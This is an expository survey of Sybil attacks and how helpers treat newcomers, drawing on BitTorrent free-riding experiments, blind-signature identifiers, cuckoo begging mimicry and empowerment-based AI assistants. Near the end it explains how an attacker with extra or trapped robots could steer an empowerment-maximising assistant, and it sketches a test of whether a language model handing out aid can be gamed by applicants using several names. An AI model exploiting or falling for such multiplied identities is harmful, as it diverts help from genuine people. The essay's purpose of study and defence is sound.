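When the helper gives cash and deducts the fee from it, even a penniless applicant can afford the fee. But if the help is a meal or a bed, or the money comes later, applicants need their own cash to pay the fee.

Friedman and Resnick give an example with rich and poor players in the game with α = 0.1. Each unit of the fee is a loss of 1 to a poor player and 0.01 to a rich one. They don't calculate the fee, but it follows from their numbers. A defector gains 1 and has a 90% chance of being in the next period, when they would have to pay for a new name. To deter defection, the fee must cause a loss of at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Feldman and Chuang derive the same condition for a related game in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*. A new name must cost more than the gain from one betrayal divided by the chance of another round.

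A fee of 1.11 is enough to deter the poor, but deterring the rich takes a fee of 111. A poor player who gets full cooperation for ten periods gains only 10, so any fee above 10, including the one needed to deter the rich, keeps poor players out. Dues have a similar problem when some players gain much more from the game than others.

Charging the poor less would solve this if the helper could tell who was poor, but an attacker who can pose as several people can presumably pose as several poor people.

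### Turnover and the treatment of strangers

The case for penalising newcomers is strongest in communities where people stay long. *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2004) studies file sharing among users who differ in generosity. Feldman and Chuang explain in *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems* that each user contributes if their generosity exceeds the current cost of contributing, which is the inverse of the proportion who contribute. If half contribute, the cost is 2, and if a quarter do, it is 4. When generosity is low, free-riding therefore drives out more contributors until the system collapses.

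If generosity is spread evenly between 0 and some maximum m, the proportion x of users who contribute must satisfy x = 1 − 1/(mx). About 72% of users can keep contributing when m = 5, but when m is below 4 the equation has no solution and the system collapses.

Giving free-riders worse service can keep such a system working, but the system can stop whitewashing only by penalising everyone who joins, including new contributors. The 2004 paper finds that this penalty significantly harms performance only when turnover is high. The journal version, Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2006), concludes that the penalty works in many scenarios.

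Friedman and Resnick's formula follows the same pattern. The average loss rises with turnover (α), from 0.5% at α = 0.01 to 5.3% at α = 0.1 and almost 18% as α approaches 0.3. These figures average over all players, so the loss is small at low turnover because there are few newcomers. Each newcomer still has a slightly negative payoff in the first period. The people who turn to a night shelter or a disaster relief office are often new, so a helper there can't count on low turnover.

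*The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* also includes a game that more closely resembles giving help. In each pair, one player can give up c to provide the other with a larger benefit b. Players called discriminators help anyone whose last recorded act was to help, and help strangers with probability p. Whitewashers never help and change names after every round. The more successful type becomes more common over time.

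If half the players start with a good mark, whitewashers win whenever discriminators help strangers with a probability p of 0.5 or more. Discriminators can win at a lower p, and they always win if they refuse every stranger. But once the whitewashers have gone, the average payoff per round is p(b − c)/2, so discriminators who help strangers just under half the time get less than half of what they would get by always helping them. If they refuse all strangers, nobody ends up helping anyone.

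The result is this harsh partly because the records are crude. A player who turns away a stranger gets a bad mark, and others then refuse to help that player. The result would probably be less harsh if such refusals didn't earn bad marks. The threshold of 0.5 also depends on how many players start with good marks. The value of p is also fixed, whereas a helper could adjust it to how recent strangers have behaved.

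### One identifier for life

In Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution, a trusted intermediary gives each person at most one special identifier for each social arena, such as an auction site or a set of support groups. People can still use ordinary names, but everyone defects against anyone who does, so all players choose the special identifiers. The simple rule for permanent names then works again, without dues for newcomers. Unlike dues, these "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers also prevent people from holding several names at once.

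The intermediary has to know who has applied, but it doesn't have to know which identifier each person uses. A technique called a blind signature keeps the two apart. Friedman and Resnick explain it with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. The applicant types a new identifier on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name.
2. The intermediary checks her signature, and checks that she hasn't applied before, without opening the envelope.
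3. The intermediary signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies that signature onto the letter.
4. The applicant takes out the letter and shows it to others as proof that her identifier is valid.

In the electronic version, the identifier is the public half of a new pair of cryptographic keys. The applicant uses the private half to sign her messages, so nobody else can use her identifier. She hides the identifier from the intermediary by multiplying it by a random factor, which she can remove after the intermediary has signed the result.

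In a toy version of RSA, a common signature method, all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The intermediary signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, and keeps the exponent 7 secret. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it, which gives back the original number.

Suppose the applicant's identifier is 5. She picks a random number, 2, and cubes it to get 8. She multiplies 5 by 8 to get 40, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 7. The intermediary signs the 7 and returns 28. She divides 28 by 2 to get 14, which is a valid signature on 5 because 14 cubed is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The intermediary has seen only 7 and 28, so it won't recognise 5 or 14 when she uses them. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

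The intermediary might still guess who owns an identifier by noticing which one appears soon after a request. Applicants can prevent this by waiting a random time before using their identifiers. An attacker can borrow other people's real identities to obtain more identifiers, but Friedman and Resnick expect most people to refuse to lend an identity that gives access to much else in their lives. The intermediary also has to choose how much each arena covers. If a food bank and an addiction clinic share an arena, a person can't escape a bad record by moving between them, but staff can connect the person's visits to both.

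Losing an identifier is another problem. Because the signature was blind, the intermediary doesn't know which identifier to cancel, so anyone who gets a replacement might end up with two. A strict intermediary would refuse to replace it, which is hard on somebody whose only copy was on a stolen phone.

### People who cannot get the identifier

Friedman and Resnick assume that everyone already has a private key tied to their true identity. For a helper, establishing that tie is most of the difficulty. The intermediary can count only people whom someone else has already identified, and a refugee without papers has no recognised signature to put on the envelope. She may be worse off than under dues, where newcomers are treated badly for one period, because here everyone defects against ordinary names for as long as people use them.

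In *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*, Ford and Strauss (2008) point out that other everyday proofs of identity are also unevenly distributed. Some people have several credit cards, phone numbers, addresses or passports, while others have none. But everyone has exactly one body. A helper can use this fact by taking fingerprints, as a lender did in a field trial in Malawi, but Ford and Strauss propose a way to use it that records nothing about the person.

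In what Ford and Strauss call a pseudonym party, people attend local events held on the same day each year. Each attendee gets a certificate and a hand stamp that takes a few days to wear off, so nobody can collect a second certificate elsewhere. The certificate lets its holder create one account on each participating service without showing a document or giving a name. Ford and Strauss expect the costs to resemble those of elections, which they put at $1–3 per voter in developed countries and $4–8 in stable countries with less electoral experience. The services have to trust the organisers, who could print extra certificates for themselves. Later proposals for personhood credentials would also let people prove they are unique without revealing who they are.

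Pseudonym parties work for people who have no identity papers, but they exclude people who are too ill to travel, and anyone who arrives the day after has to wait a year. Monthly parties would shorten the wait, but certificates would then have to expire every month, so everyone who still needed help would have to attend every time.

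## Experiments on file-sharing networks that help newcomers

In Friedman and Resnick's model, veterans treat newcomers badly to deter cheats. Bram Cohen, who designed the file-sharing system BitTorrent, did nearly the opposite and had every participant set aside some capacity for strangers. Anyone can join with a modified program, so researchers could test on real networks what happens when someone takes this help and gives nothing back.

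### How BitTorrent peers trade

People who want the same file send each other pieces of it, so the publisher doesn't have to send everyone a full copy. Their programs, called peers, form a swarm. A server called a tracker gives each new peer the addresses of up to 50 others. Peers that have the whole file and keep uploading it are called seeders.

By default, a BitTorrent peer uploads to only four others at a time. As Cohen (2003) explains in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, the peer reviews its choice every ten seconds and favours the neighbours sending it data fastest. A peer that has just joined has nothing to send, so it can't be chosen this way. But each peer also uploads to one neighbour regardless of what that neighbour has sent, and picks a new one every 30 seconds. Cohen calls this optimistic unchoking, where "choking" a neighbour means refusing to upload to it.

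Cohen (2003) justified the random slot by self-interest. A peer that rewarded only its current partners would never discover better ones, so it has to upload to someone first. *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification* (Cohen, 2008) also mentions newcomers. The random slot is one of four, and a new connection is three times as likely to start in it, to give the new peer a decent chance of getting a complete piece to trade.

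Seeders also help peers that haven't contributed. They need no data from other peers, so they can't choose recipients by how much each one sends them. They favour the peers to which they can upload fastest, whether or not those peers share with anyone else.

### A client that only takes

In *Free-riding in BitTorrent Networks with the Large View Exploit*, Sirivianos, Park and colleagues (2007) modified a BitTorrent client so that it never uploaded. Every 15 seconds it contacted the tracker as if it had just joined, collected more peer addresses, and connected to every one it learned of.

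The extra connections help because each one is another chance at a random slot. If each neighbour chooses evenly among 50 peers, a peer with 50 neighbours will hold one random slot at a time on average, and a peer with 250 will hold five. A peer with more connections also finds more seeders.

The researchers ran the modified client next to an ordinary one in 15 public swarms, and it finished first in 12. They ran each test only once, but if both clients were equally likely to finish first, the modified one would win at least 12 of 15 tests less than 2% of the time. It lost in three swarms of about 50 to 75 peers with few seeders, where an ordinary client already had the addresses of most of the peers.

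Other experiments used swarms of about 300 downloaders on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research machines. Every downloader wanted the same 12-megabyte file and had the same speed limit. The table shows mean download times in seconds.

| Share of free-riders | Free-riders | Compliant peers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 741 |
| 10% | 823 | 872 |
| 40% | 1,299 | 1,290 |
| 60% | 1,720 | 1,581 |

When only 1% of peers were free-riders, they finished in an average of 644 seconds, 13% faster than peers in a fully compliant swarm. At 10%, free-riders still finished faster than the compliant peers in their swarm, but both groups were slower than peers in a fully compliant one. At 60%, too few peers were uploading to fill the free-riders' many connections, and the compliant peers did better by trading among themselves, though they still took more than twice as long as in a fully compliant swarm.

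Each free-rider in this experiment used one identity, so it was not a Sybil attack. The experiment shows how much a stranger can collect from many helpers who don't share information about it. Extra identities could bring in the same help. For example, if the tracker limited how often each client could ask for addresses, a client could pose as several. Sirivianos and colleagues also mention an earlier conjecture that a peer listed several times by the tracker would get more random slots.

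The researchers tested something close to whitewashing. Some free-riders disconnected from a peer that had stopped serving them, then reconnected so that the peer forgot their history. This slowed both the free-riders, whose mean time at the 10% level was 852 seconds instead of 823, and the compliant peers. The researchers think the constant reconnecting kept compliant peers from finding one another, so less data circulated.

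The researchers' proposed defence would let each internet address connect only to a list of peers that others can compute and check. A newcomer would have to wait for the next update of the membership list before connecting to anyone. People behind a shared address would share a list of peers, so the researchers suggest making it longer than an ordinary client needs. Many BitTorrent clients already accept only one connection per address, which makes Sybil attacks harder but can turn away a second person in the same household.

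Locher, Moore and colleagues (2006) built a similar client, BitThief. In *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap*, they report that it could download entire files without contributing any real data, even when there were no seeders. Li, Yu and Wu reach a more favourable conclusion in *Free-Riding on BitTorrent-Like Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Systems*. In their mathematical model, BitTorrent's incentives prevent free-riding when there are no seeders but may fail when there are many. Both findings could hold if free-riding without seeders is possible but too slow to be worthwhile. Seeders also mattered a great deal in the public swarms, where the modified client won in one small swarm that had about 31 of them.

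### Two Sybil attacks on equal slots

*BitTorrent is an Auction* (Levin, LaCurts and colleagues, 2008) argues that a BitTorrent peer runs an auction in which its neighbours bid by uploading to it. If the peer has four slots, the three highest bidders each get a quarter of its upload capacity, and a randomly chosen neighbour gets the last quarter. A neighbour that barely wins a slot gets as much as one that bids ten times more.

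The random slot is vulnerable to the simplest Sybil attack. An attacker who is one of 50 candidates has a 2% chance of getting it. With ten names among 59 candidates, the chance is 17%. Levin and colleagues say that S names get S times as many slots, which is roughly right as long as the false names are a small share of the candidates. Fresh names are even more valuable because the slot favors new connections. As with equal shares of a budget, a peer always gains by adding another name.

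An attacker can also use several names to win more of the auctioned slots. Suppose a peer uploads 100 kilobytes per second, 25 through each slot, and its three highest bidders are sending it 20, 12 and 5. An attacker who can upload up to 30 wins a slot under one name with any bid above 5, but receives only 25 however much it bids. If it uses two names and bids slightly more than 12 under each, it wins two slots and receives 50 for a total bid of a little over 24.

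This attack works because the equal split makes one large bid worth less than two medium ones. In 2008, Levin and colleagues knew of no client that used it.

### Paying in proportion

Their remedy is to return data to each neighbour in proportion to what it sent in the previous round. If a peer has capacity B, the attacker sends it C in total and everyone else sends it y, the attacker gets

B × C/(C + y).

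As with a fixed claim, splitting a contribution C among several names doesn't change the total received. A name that sends cᵢ gets B × cᵢ/(C + y), and the cᵢ add up to C, so together the names get B × C/(C + y). In the example, a contribution of 24 alongside the others' 37 gets 39.3, whether it comes from one name or two. In practice, two names do slightly worse because each has to exchange its own protocol messages.

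Proportional division also deals with invented claims in this setting, because the peer measures each contribution as the data arrive. A false identity that sends no data therefore doesn't increase the attacker's total contribution.

The proof applies to one peer and holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. In *Tight Incentive Analysis on Sybil Attacks to Market Equilibrium of Resource Exchange*, Cheng, Deng and colleagues (2022) consider a whole network in which peers keep adjusting to one another until their trades settle down. They prove that an attacker in such a network can gain by splitting into several identities, getting up to twice the honest amount but never more.

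In a small example, Ada, Bo, Cy and Di are connected in a line, and each can upload 100 units of data and trade only with their neighbors. If everyone keeps returning data in proportion to what they receive, the trades settle with Ada and Bo exchanging 100 and Cy and Di exchanging 100. Bo then splits into two identities, one that sends Ada 1 and another that sends Cy 99. Ada has nobody else to trade with, so she still sends Bo 100. Cy gets 99 from Bo and 100 from Di, and returns 49.7 to Bo. Bo therefore receives 149.7 instead of 100, mostly at the expense of Ada, who receives only 1.

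Levin and colleagues built PropShare, a client that follows the proportional rule. They compared it with the standard client and with BitTyrant, which other researchers had designed to find the lowest winning bids. In 21 public swarms, PropShare was about as fast as BitTyrant and beat the standard client in all but one. They also ran swarms of about 110 PlanetLab machines. A single PropShare client among BitTyrant clients averaged 70.5 seconds, compared with 86.9 for a single BitTyrant client in the same swarm position. Among PropShare clients, the two performed about the same, at 107 and 109 seconds. All-BitTyrant swarms were faster overall because their clients quickly increase their uploads to one another.

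These tests show that the proportional rule is fast enough for people to adopt. They don't test whether it resists Sybil attacks; the evidence for that is the proof. Levin and colleagues say that one failed attempt to game a system hardly shows that it can't be gamed.

PropShare also needs a way to start trading with strangers, so the client returns 80% of its capacity in proportional shares and uses the rest to try out new neighbours. The proof covers only the 80%, so an attacker with many identities could still target the other 20%.

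### Making newcomers contribute while they receive

Levin and colleagues note that removing the random slot punishes free-riders more but slows downloads on average. They propose replacing it with a scheme in which a newcomer earns its first block of data by delivering that block to someone else. Suppose a newcomer, N, asks an established peer, A, for help, and A already trades with another peer, B.

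1. A encrypts a block and sends it to N. A also sends B a short fingerprint of the encrypted block.
2. N forwards the encrypted block to B, while B sends A an encrypted block of its own.
3. B checks N's delivery against the fingerprint and confirms to A that it matches.
4. A releases its key to N and B, and B releases its key to A.

N, the newcomer, ends up with a usable block and has uploaded as much as it downloaded. A has sent one block and received one, so it has lost nothing by helping N. If N is really B under a second name, the attacker has still uploaded one block to get one block. N must trust A to release the key. Levin and colleagues suggest that A could use a weak key that N could eventually crack. They report no tests of the scheme.

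*T-Chain*, by Shin, Joe-Wong and colleagues, extends the idea to every exchange. A donor sends an encrypted piece and names a third peer whom the recipient must repay. When the third peer confirms the payment, the donor releases the key, and the third peer must then repay somebody else. If the recipient is a newcomer with nothing to send, the donor picks a piece that the third peer also needs, so the newcomer can pass it on. This adds about 1% to BitTorrent's normal bandwidth and storage. Nobody keeps reputations, so a peer can't take a new name to escape a bad record or collect a newcomer's allowance.

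Still, Shin and colleagues prove that everyone gains by following the rules only if the three parties to an exchange don't collude. They argue that collusion is difficult because the donor chooses the third peer, but this protection weakens if an attacker has many names. If one attacker controlled half the donor's eligible neighbours, it would owe about half of its return uploads to its own other names, which could confirm uploads they never received.

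### Judging strangers by earlier strangers

Peers can also help without immediate repayment and adjust how much they give. In *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Feldman and colleagues simulated 100 peers over 1,000 rounds. A peer gained 7 points for a download and lost 1 for an upload, so everyone would score 6 per round if all cooperated. At the start, a third of the peers always helped, a third never helped, and a third helped others according to how much those peers had given relative to what they had taken. Peers tended to switch to whichever strategy was scoring best. Those who never helped took a new name after every transaction, so they always looked like newcomers.

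The simulations compared three ways for the reciprocating peers to treat strangers:

- **Always help.** Cooperation failed completely, because changing names was the most profitable strategy.
- **Never help.** This worked when all peers could see everyone's record, since a newcomer could build a record by helping others. It failed when peers knew only how others had treated them personally, because two strangers who refuse each other never get started. It also failed with shared records if no peers started out helping unconditionally.
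- **Help as often as recent strangers have reciprocated.** With shared records, this did as well as refusing strangers until about 10% of peers were being replaced after every transaction. With private records it did much better, because it allowed cooperation to begin.

Under the adaptive policy, a peer sets its probability of helping a stranger using a running ratio of what strangers have given to what they have taken. If strangers have recently given 3 units and taken 6, the peer helps the next one with probability 0.5. To make the ratio reflect recent behaviour, the peer rescales the two numbers before each update so that they add up to a constant, which was 10 in the simulations.

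Suppose strangers have given 5 units and taken 5, so the next stranger is certain to get help. If that stranger takes one unit and gives nothing, the ratio of giving to taking falls to 5/6, or 0.83. After a second such stranger it is 0.70, after five it is 0.45, and after ten it is 0.24. An attacker who can create identities for free would need about 22 requests on average to get help those ten times, so the policy limits how much an attacker can extract. But a genuine newcomer who arrives next has only a 24% chance of getting help. It would take about five strangers in a row who give something to restore the original ratio.

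The policy therefore penalizes newcomers for what earlier attackers did. In the simulations, each peer kept its own ratio, so a newcomer's treatment also depended on which peer she asked. An attacker could also hurt newcomers deliberately by sending in many false identities before they arrive.

*Persistent BitTorrent Trackers* (Wicht, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes private trackers, file-sharing communities that typically admit only people who have uploaded enough relative to their downloads in other communities. This keeps out many free-riders, but also anyone who has not yet belonged to another community. Experienced members can also lose their standing. When European police shut down OiNK, a well-known private tracker, in 2007, its members could not take their records to other communities.

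The records are also easy to fake, because members' own software reports them, or because two names belonging to one person can upload to each other. Wicht and colleagues propose that recipients sign a receipt for the data they get, and that the records be stored where they would survive a shutdown. Signed receipts would stop people from claiming uploads to strangers that never happened, but on their own they wouldn't stop someone who controls both the sending and the receiving name.

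### Recipients who can never reciprocate

A BitTorrent newcomer needs help for only a few minutes, because it can trade as soon as it has one piece of the file. That first piece is more like a loan than a gift. By contrast, someone who comes to a food bank because of a permanent disability may never be able to give anything back.

Most of these defences fail people who cannot contribute. A proportional rule gives nothing to anybody who contributes nothing. The schemes with encrypted blocks accept newcomers who have no data of their own, but still require some upload capacity. T-Chain gives a recipient unencrypted data when no other peer needs anything, but not when the recipient is unable to upload. On private trackers, even willing members can fail to maintain the record they need. Wicht and colleagues cite research on "credit squeezes", in which these members have too few opportunities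 to upload.

The adaptive policy would fail even without an attacker if all recipients were genuine but none could reciprocate, because the ratio would fall just as it does when they are all cheats. Starting from 5 and 5, the twenty-first recipient would have an 8% chance of getting help. A helper could replace reciprocation with another measure, such as the proportion of a sample of recent newcomers that staff found to be genuine. Newcomers would then still lose out when earlier applicants were dishonest, but not when earlier recipients were poor.

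Seeders are the closest parallel to a charity because they give without needing anything back, and free-riders did especially well with them. The large view exploit suggests that charities can have a similar problem even if each one allows only one registration per person. If a city has twenty food banks that don't share records, one person can register at all of them under their real name. Preventing this would take a shared list, which would also let staff at each food bank see where else a person has asked for help.

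BitTorrent limits the damage somewhat, because an attack on the random slot can take only about a quarter of each peer's upload capacity. *Building Better Incentives for Robustness in BitTorrent* (2011) proposes that seeders also reserve part of their capacity for peers they have seen acting as seeders before. Sybil identities would then have to compete for the rest, but so would genuine newcomers, because the design treats any client without a long-term identifier as having no history. Under the same scheme, a food bank that serves mainly people with nothing to contribute would have few proven contributors to reserve anything for, so nearly its whole budget would be open to attackers.

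## Controlled experiments on helpers that respond to apparent need

Parent birds respond to signs of need, unlike a BitTorrent peer choosing a stranger for its random slot. The parents generally bring more food when their chicks beg harder. Some cuckoos exploit this, and biologists have used them to test whether a helper gives more when one recipient seems to be several.

### One chick that sounds like a brood

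The common cuckoo lays a single egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. The cuckoo chick hatches first and pushes the other eggs out, so it grows up alone. Its foster parents feed it for about 20 days in the nest and two weeks after it leaves, at about the rate they would feed four chicks of their own.

In *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) tested whether a single cuckoo chick gets so much food because of its size. They replaced reed warbler broods with single blackbird or song thrush chicks as heavy as a cuckoo. The warblers brought these chicks less food than they bring a cuckoo, and about as much as they bring one chick of their own.

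The calls mattered more. A single reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times per second and a blackbird or thrush chick about once. A whole brood of reed warblers makes about 3.6 calls per second, and a single cuckoo chick makes 5.6. When the researchers put a loudspeaker beside the blackbird or thrush chick and played the calls of either a cuckoo chick or a reed warbler brood, the warblers fed the chick as much as they would feed a cuckoo.

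To check whether any begging sound from a loudspeaker would have made the parents work harder, the researchers also played recordings at nests with ordinary broods. The calls of one reed warbler chick didn't increase feeding, but the calls of a cuckoo or a whole brood did.

*Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) concludes that host parents set their feeding rate by both what they see and what they hear. *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication* (Kilner, Noble and Davies, 1999) examines how cuckoos exploit this rule. A cuckoo chick shows the parents only one gape, or open mouth, where a brood would show four, and makes up for the missing three with rapid calls.

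The cuckoo's need is largely real. *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?* reports that one cuckoo grows at about the same rate as four reed warblers combined. The cuckoo therefore misleads its hosts mainly about how many chicks there are, like a hungry man who registers twice at a food bank.

Posing as several chicks also has an advantage over posing as one starving chick. Parents gain little from bringing a chick more than it can use, so exaggerating hunger should bring in extra food only up to a point. That limit is higher for four chicks because they can use more food than one. A food bank that caps each parcel at a week's food has the same weakness. The cap limits how much someone can get by exaggerating their need, but a person posing as several people can still collect several parcels.

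An ordinary chick would gain less from the trick. In a brood of four, it would do all the extra calling itself but share the extra food with three others, whereas the cuckoo has already got rid of its nestmates.

### A wing that looks like a mouth

Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo chicks also evict their nestmates, but they use a visual version of the trick. Each wing has a bare yellow patch about the same colour as the inside of the chick's mouth. Tanaka and Ueda (2005), in *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging*, propose that a chick looks like more than one nestling when it displays a patch to a foster parent arriving with food. They tested this by blackening the patches. Live Science's *Murder and Deceit* reports that these chicks got less food.

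Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda (2005), in *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition*, also saw foster parents try to put food on the patch instead of in the chick's mouth. The parents seem to have mistaken the patch for a mouth, though the researchers say only that the birds may have overestimated the size of the brood. Without this observation, the previous result could mean that the patch is simply an eye-catching signal of hunger.

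### False number or exaggerated need

Blair (2024), in *Begging Call Mimicry and Host Manipulation by Brood-Parasitic Honeyguides*, points out that nobody has specifically tested whether these cuckoo chicks succeed by imitating a brood or by exaggerating the signals of a single hungry chick. The reed warbler recordings don't fully separate the two explanations, because a fast stream of calls could come from several chicks or from one very hungry chick. Hungry barn swallow chicks, for example, beg more often than well-fed ones. A cleaner test would keep the overall call rate fixed and vary only the number of distinct voices.

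Blair studied two African honeyguides, whose chicks kill the host's young and then receive as much food as a whole brood would. Blair compared recordings and found that honeyguide chicks mimic the host's chicks but don't specifically reproduce the sound of several, although biologists had suggested that they mimic a brood. It is still unclear why the host parents bring so much food. In a playback experiment in Zambia, Blair altered how the loudness of the calls rose and fell, and this didn't appear to matter.

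Exaggerating a signal doesn't always work either. Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, tested biologists' long-held idea that the common cuckoo's bright red mouth stimulates feeding. They reddened the mouths of nestlings in robin, dunnock and reed warbler nests, but the parents gave them no more food than other nestlings. Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011), in *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, object that such experiments didn't take bird vision into account. They calculated that the hawk-cuckoo's signals, especially the wing patch, are more visible to birds than a host chick's mouth. The patch could therefore work partly by exaggeration, although they say this still needs an experiment.

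In the most recent playback test, cuckoo begging calls reduced parental care. For *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) studied barn swallows in north-eastern China, where cuckoos rarely use swallow nests. They played recordings from a speaker within 30 centimetres of each nest and counted the parents' feeding visits for an hour per treatment. Across three breeding seasons, they used a silent control at 93 nests, swallow calls at 88, and calls from cuckoos raised by Oriental reed warblers at 90. In the last season, they also tested the calls of a cuckoo raised by swallows, at 45 nests.

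Males made fewer visits during both kinds of cuckoo call than during silence or swallow calls. Females did so only during the calls of cuckoos raised by reed warblers. Tian and colleagues conclude that cuckoo calls suited to a common host may not work on an uncommon one.

This is weaker evidence against brood mimicry than it may seem. The silent hour always came first, and the cuckoo recordings were 3 to 6 decibels quieter than the swallow recordings. The swallow-raised cuckoo calls all came from one chick, recorded on a phone. Even the swallow calls had no clear effect. Males responded differently to them than to silence, but this difference disappeared when the researchers analysed the earlier and later seasons separately. If extra begging from their own species doesn't reliably change how much swallows feed their chicks, their response to cuckoo calls is poor evidence of whether they can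 be misled about how many chicks they have.

### What suspicion costs the hosts

Some birds refuse to feed a lone chick. According to the University of Cambridge, fairy-wrens reject cuckoo chicks at 40% of nests. The mother stops feeding the chick, which starves, and starts a new nest. She recognises the cuckoo partly because it is alone, while her own broods usually have three or four chicks. She is more likely to reject a chick if its call sounds wrong. She would presumably also be suspicious of a fairy-wren chick that had lost its siblings.

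Reed warblers accept any chick, but some desert a cuckoo before it leaves the nest. The length of time they have been feeding it triggers the desertion, and neither the effort nor the chick being alone explains it. A helper with a time limit doesn't need to recognise a cheat, but it would also abandon a genuine chick that grew unusually slowly.

Davies describes Lotem's argument that parents can go wrong by learning from their first brood what their own chicks look like. If that brood is a lone cuckoo, they will learn the cuckoo's appearance and reject their own chicks from then on. Accepting every chick can therefore be a better rule than learning to recognize their own.

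Davies gives figures for the trade-off between leakage and exclusion error in egg rejection. Reed warblers that try to remove a well-disguised cuckoo egg pick the wrong egg 30% of the time. When they pick the right one, they still break half an egg of their own on average. The table shows how many of their own eggs they can expect to raise.

| Policy | No cuckoo egg in the nest | Cuckoo egg in the nest |
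|---|---|---|
| Accept every egg | 4 | 0 |
| Reject a suspicious egg | 3.6 | 1.75 |

If a fraction p of nests contain a cuckoo egg, accepting everything yields 4(1 − p), and rejecting yields 3.6(1 − p) + 1.75p. The two are equal when p is about 19%. Below that, a warbler does better to accept every egg.

The birds' behaviour roughly fits this calculation. Cuckoos used 22% of the nests at Davies's study sites in 1985 and 9% in 1986. The warblers accepted 97% of well-matched model eggs, but rejected 56% when the researchers put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. As cuckoos became rarer over the next decade, the share of nests at which the warblers rejected a badly matched egg fell from 75% to 25%. Like the file-sharing policy that adjusts to how recent strangers have behaved, the warblers' response depends on how common cheating is. But the 19% threshold is based only on the warblers' own losses,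 and a charity would also have to decide how bad it is to turn away someone in need.

### Artificial helpers that widen other agents' options

Researchers have also trained software agents to help people without knowing what those people want. *AvE* (2020), short for Assistance via Empowerment, rewards an assistant for increasing a person's empowerment, which is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable future states the person can reach. Someone in a locked room with 4 reachable positions has an empowerment of 2 bits, because 2² = 4. If the assistant opens the door and the person can then reach 16 positions in total, empowerment rises to 4 bits.

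Because the measure is logarithmic, extra options count for more when a person has few. The same 12 extra positions would add only 0.16 bits for someone who could already reach 100. An assistant trained this way therefore tends to favour the worst off, though less strictly than a worst-off-first rule would. It can't outperform an assistant that knows the person's goal, but it can help when the goal is hard to infer.

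*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) estimates empowerment with a machine-learning method that can handle more complex environments. Its experiments used simulated people. The paper notes that its objective can be read as maximising the empowerment of all outside agents, but is easy to adapt to a single person. It also warns developers to be careful about whose empowerment they maximise, because power has historically been unequal.

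Whether extra identities help an attacker depends on how the assistant counts agents and combines their gains. Suppose an assistant can open only one of two doors. The first would increase the number of positions Vera can reach from 2 to 16, a gain of 3 bits. The second would increase the number that each of an attacker's two robots can reach from 4 to 16, a gain of 2 bits each. An assistant that adds up gains opens the second door, because the robots gain 4 bits in total and Vera would gain only 3. If the attacker had only one robot, the assistant would open Vera's door instead.

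An assistant that always helps the agent with the lowest empowerment would choose Vera, who has 1 bit of empowerment while each robot has 2. But the attacker can shut a third robot in a cupboard where it can reach only one position, so its empowerment is 0. The assistant will then free that robot first, just as aid that goes to the worst-off first goes to an empty, fake household.

Another option is to treat all outside agents as one actor and count the states they can reach together. A second name for the same robot then adds nothing, because a machine with 4 positions still reaches only 4 states. But two such robots that move independently reach 4 × 4 = 16 joint states, or 4 bits, which is the sum of their separate 2-bit scores. The joint measure therefore removes the gain from duplicate names but not from additional machines, including software agents that can act on their own.

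If the assistant serves only one chosen person, extra identities no longer add to a total, but everyone else may suffer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant that helps its user can reduce a bystander's empowerment. An attacker who became the chosen user could therefore disempower others as well as take up the assistant's time.

None of these three papers tests what happens when one party poses as several. The examples with Vera and the robots follow from the definition of empowerment, and a trained assistant might respond differently.

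### Separating the two lies in a language model

Researchers can work out how an empowerment-based assistant should respond to extra identities because they chose the formula for its objective. A language model that hands out aid in response to written requests has no such formula to inspect. The bird experiments and empowerment papers don't establish whether such a model would give an applicant more for using four names instead of one.

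A test would have to vary the described hardship and the number of applicants separately. Suppose one applicant asks for help with 400 dollars of rent. To test the effect of exaggerated hardship, researchers could have the same applicant describe worse hardship while owing the same amount. To test the effect of multiplied identities, they could send four requests for 100 dollars each under different names, all describing the original hardship. If the model gave more in total to the four than to the one, the number of names would be the likely cause, because the total rent owed and the hardship described would be the same.

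The researchers would also need to include genuine applicants whose requests look alike, such as four refugees who had the same caseworker and used the same template. A model that refused all near-identical requests would stop a careless attacker, but it would also turn away the refugees.

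## Measurements of Sybil detection from social links

A helper who gets four similar requests and can't tell whether they come from four refugees or one attacker could look at whom the applicants know. An attacker can create any number of accounts, but a real person has to agree before becoming friends with one. The fake accounts therefore connect to the rest of a social network only through the real people who have accepted them. Computer scientists call the links between fake accounts and real people attack edges. If 1,000 fake accounts have only five attack edges, they form a large group with very few links to everyone else, and software can look for that pattern.

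This approach needs at least one trusted account to start from, but it doesn't need an authority to vouch for every identity. Douceur thought strangers could hardly manage without such an authority.

### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) proposed a test that any member of a network can apply to any other without seeing the whole network. The member running the test is the verifier, and the member seeking acceptance is the suspect.

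1. Each member fixes a random rule for passing messages on. A message from a given friend always goes to the same next friend, and messages from different friends never leave by the same link.
2. The suspect sends a cryptographic key along a route of fixed length, and the members on the route record it.
3. The verifier traces a route of the same length.
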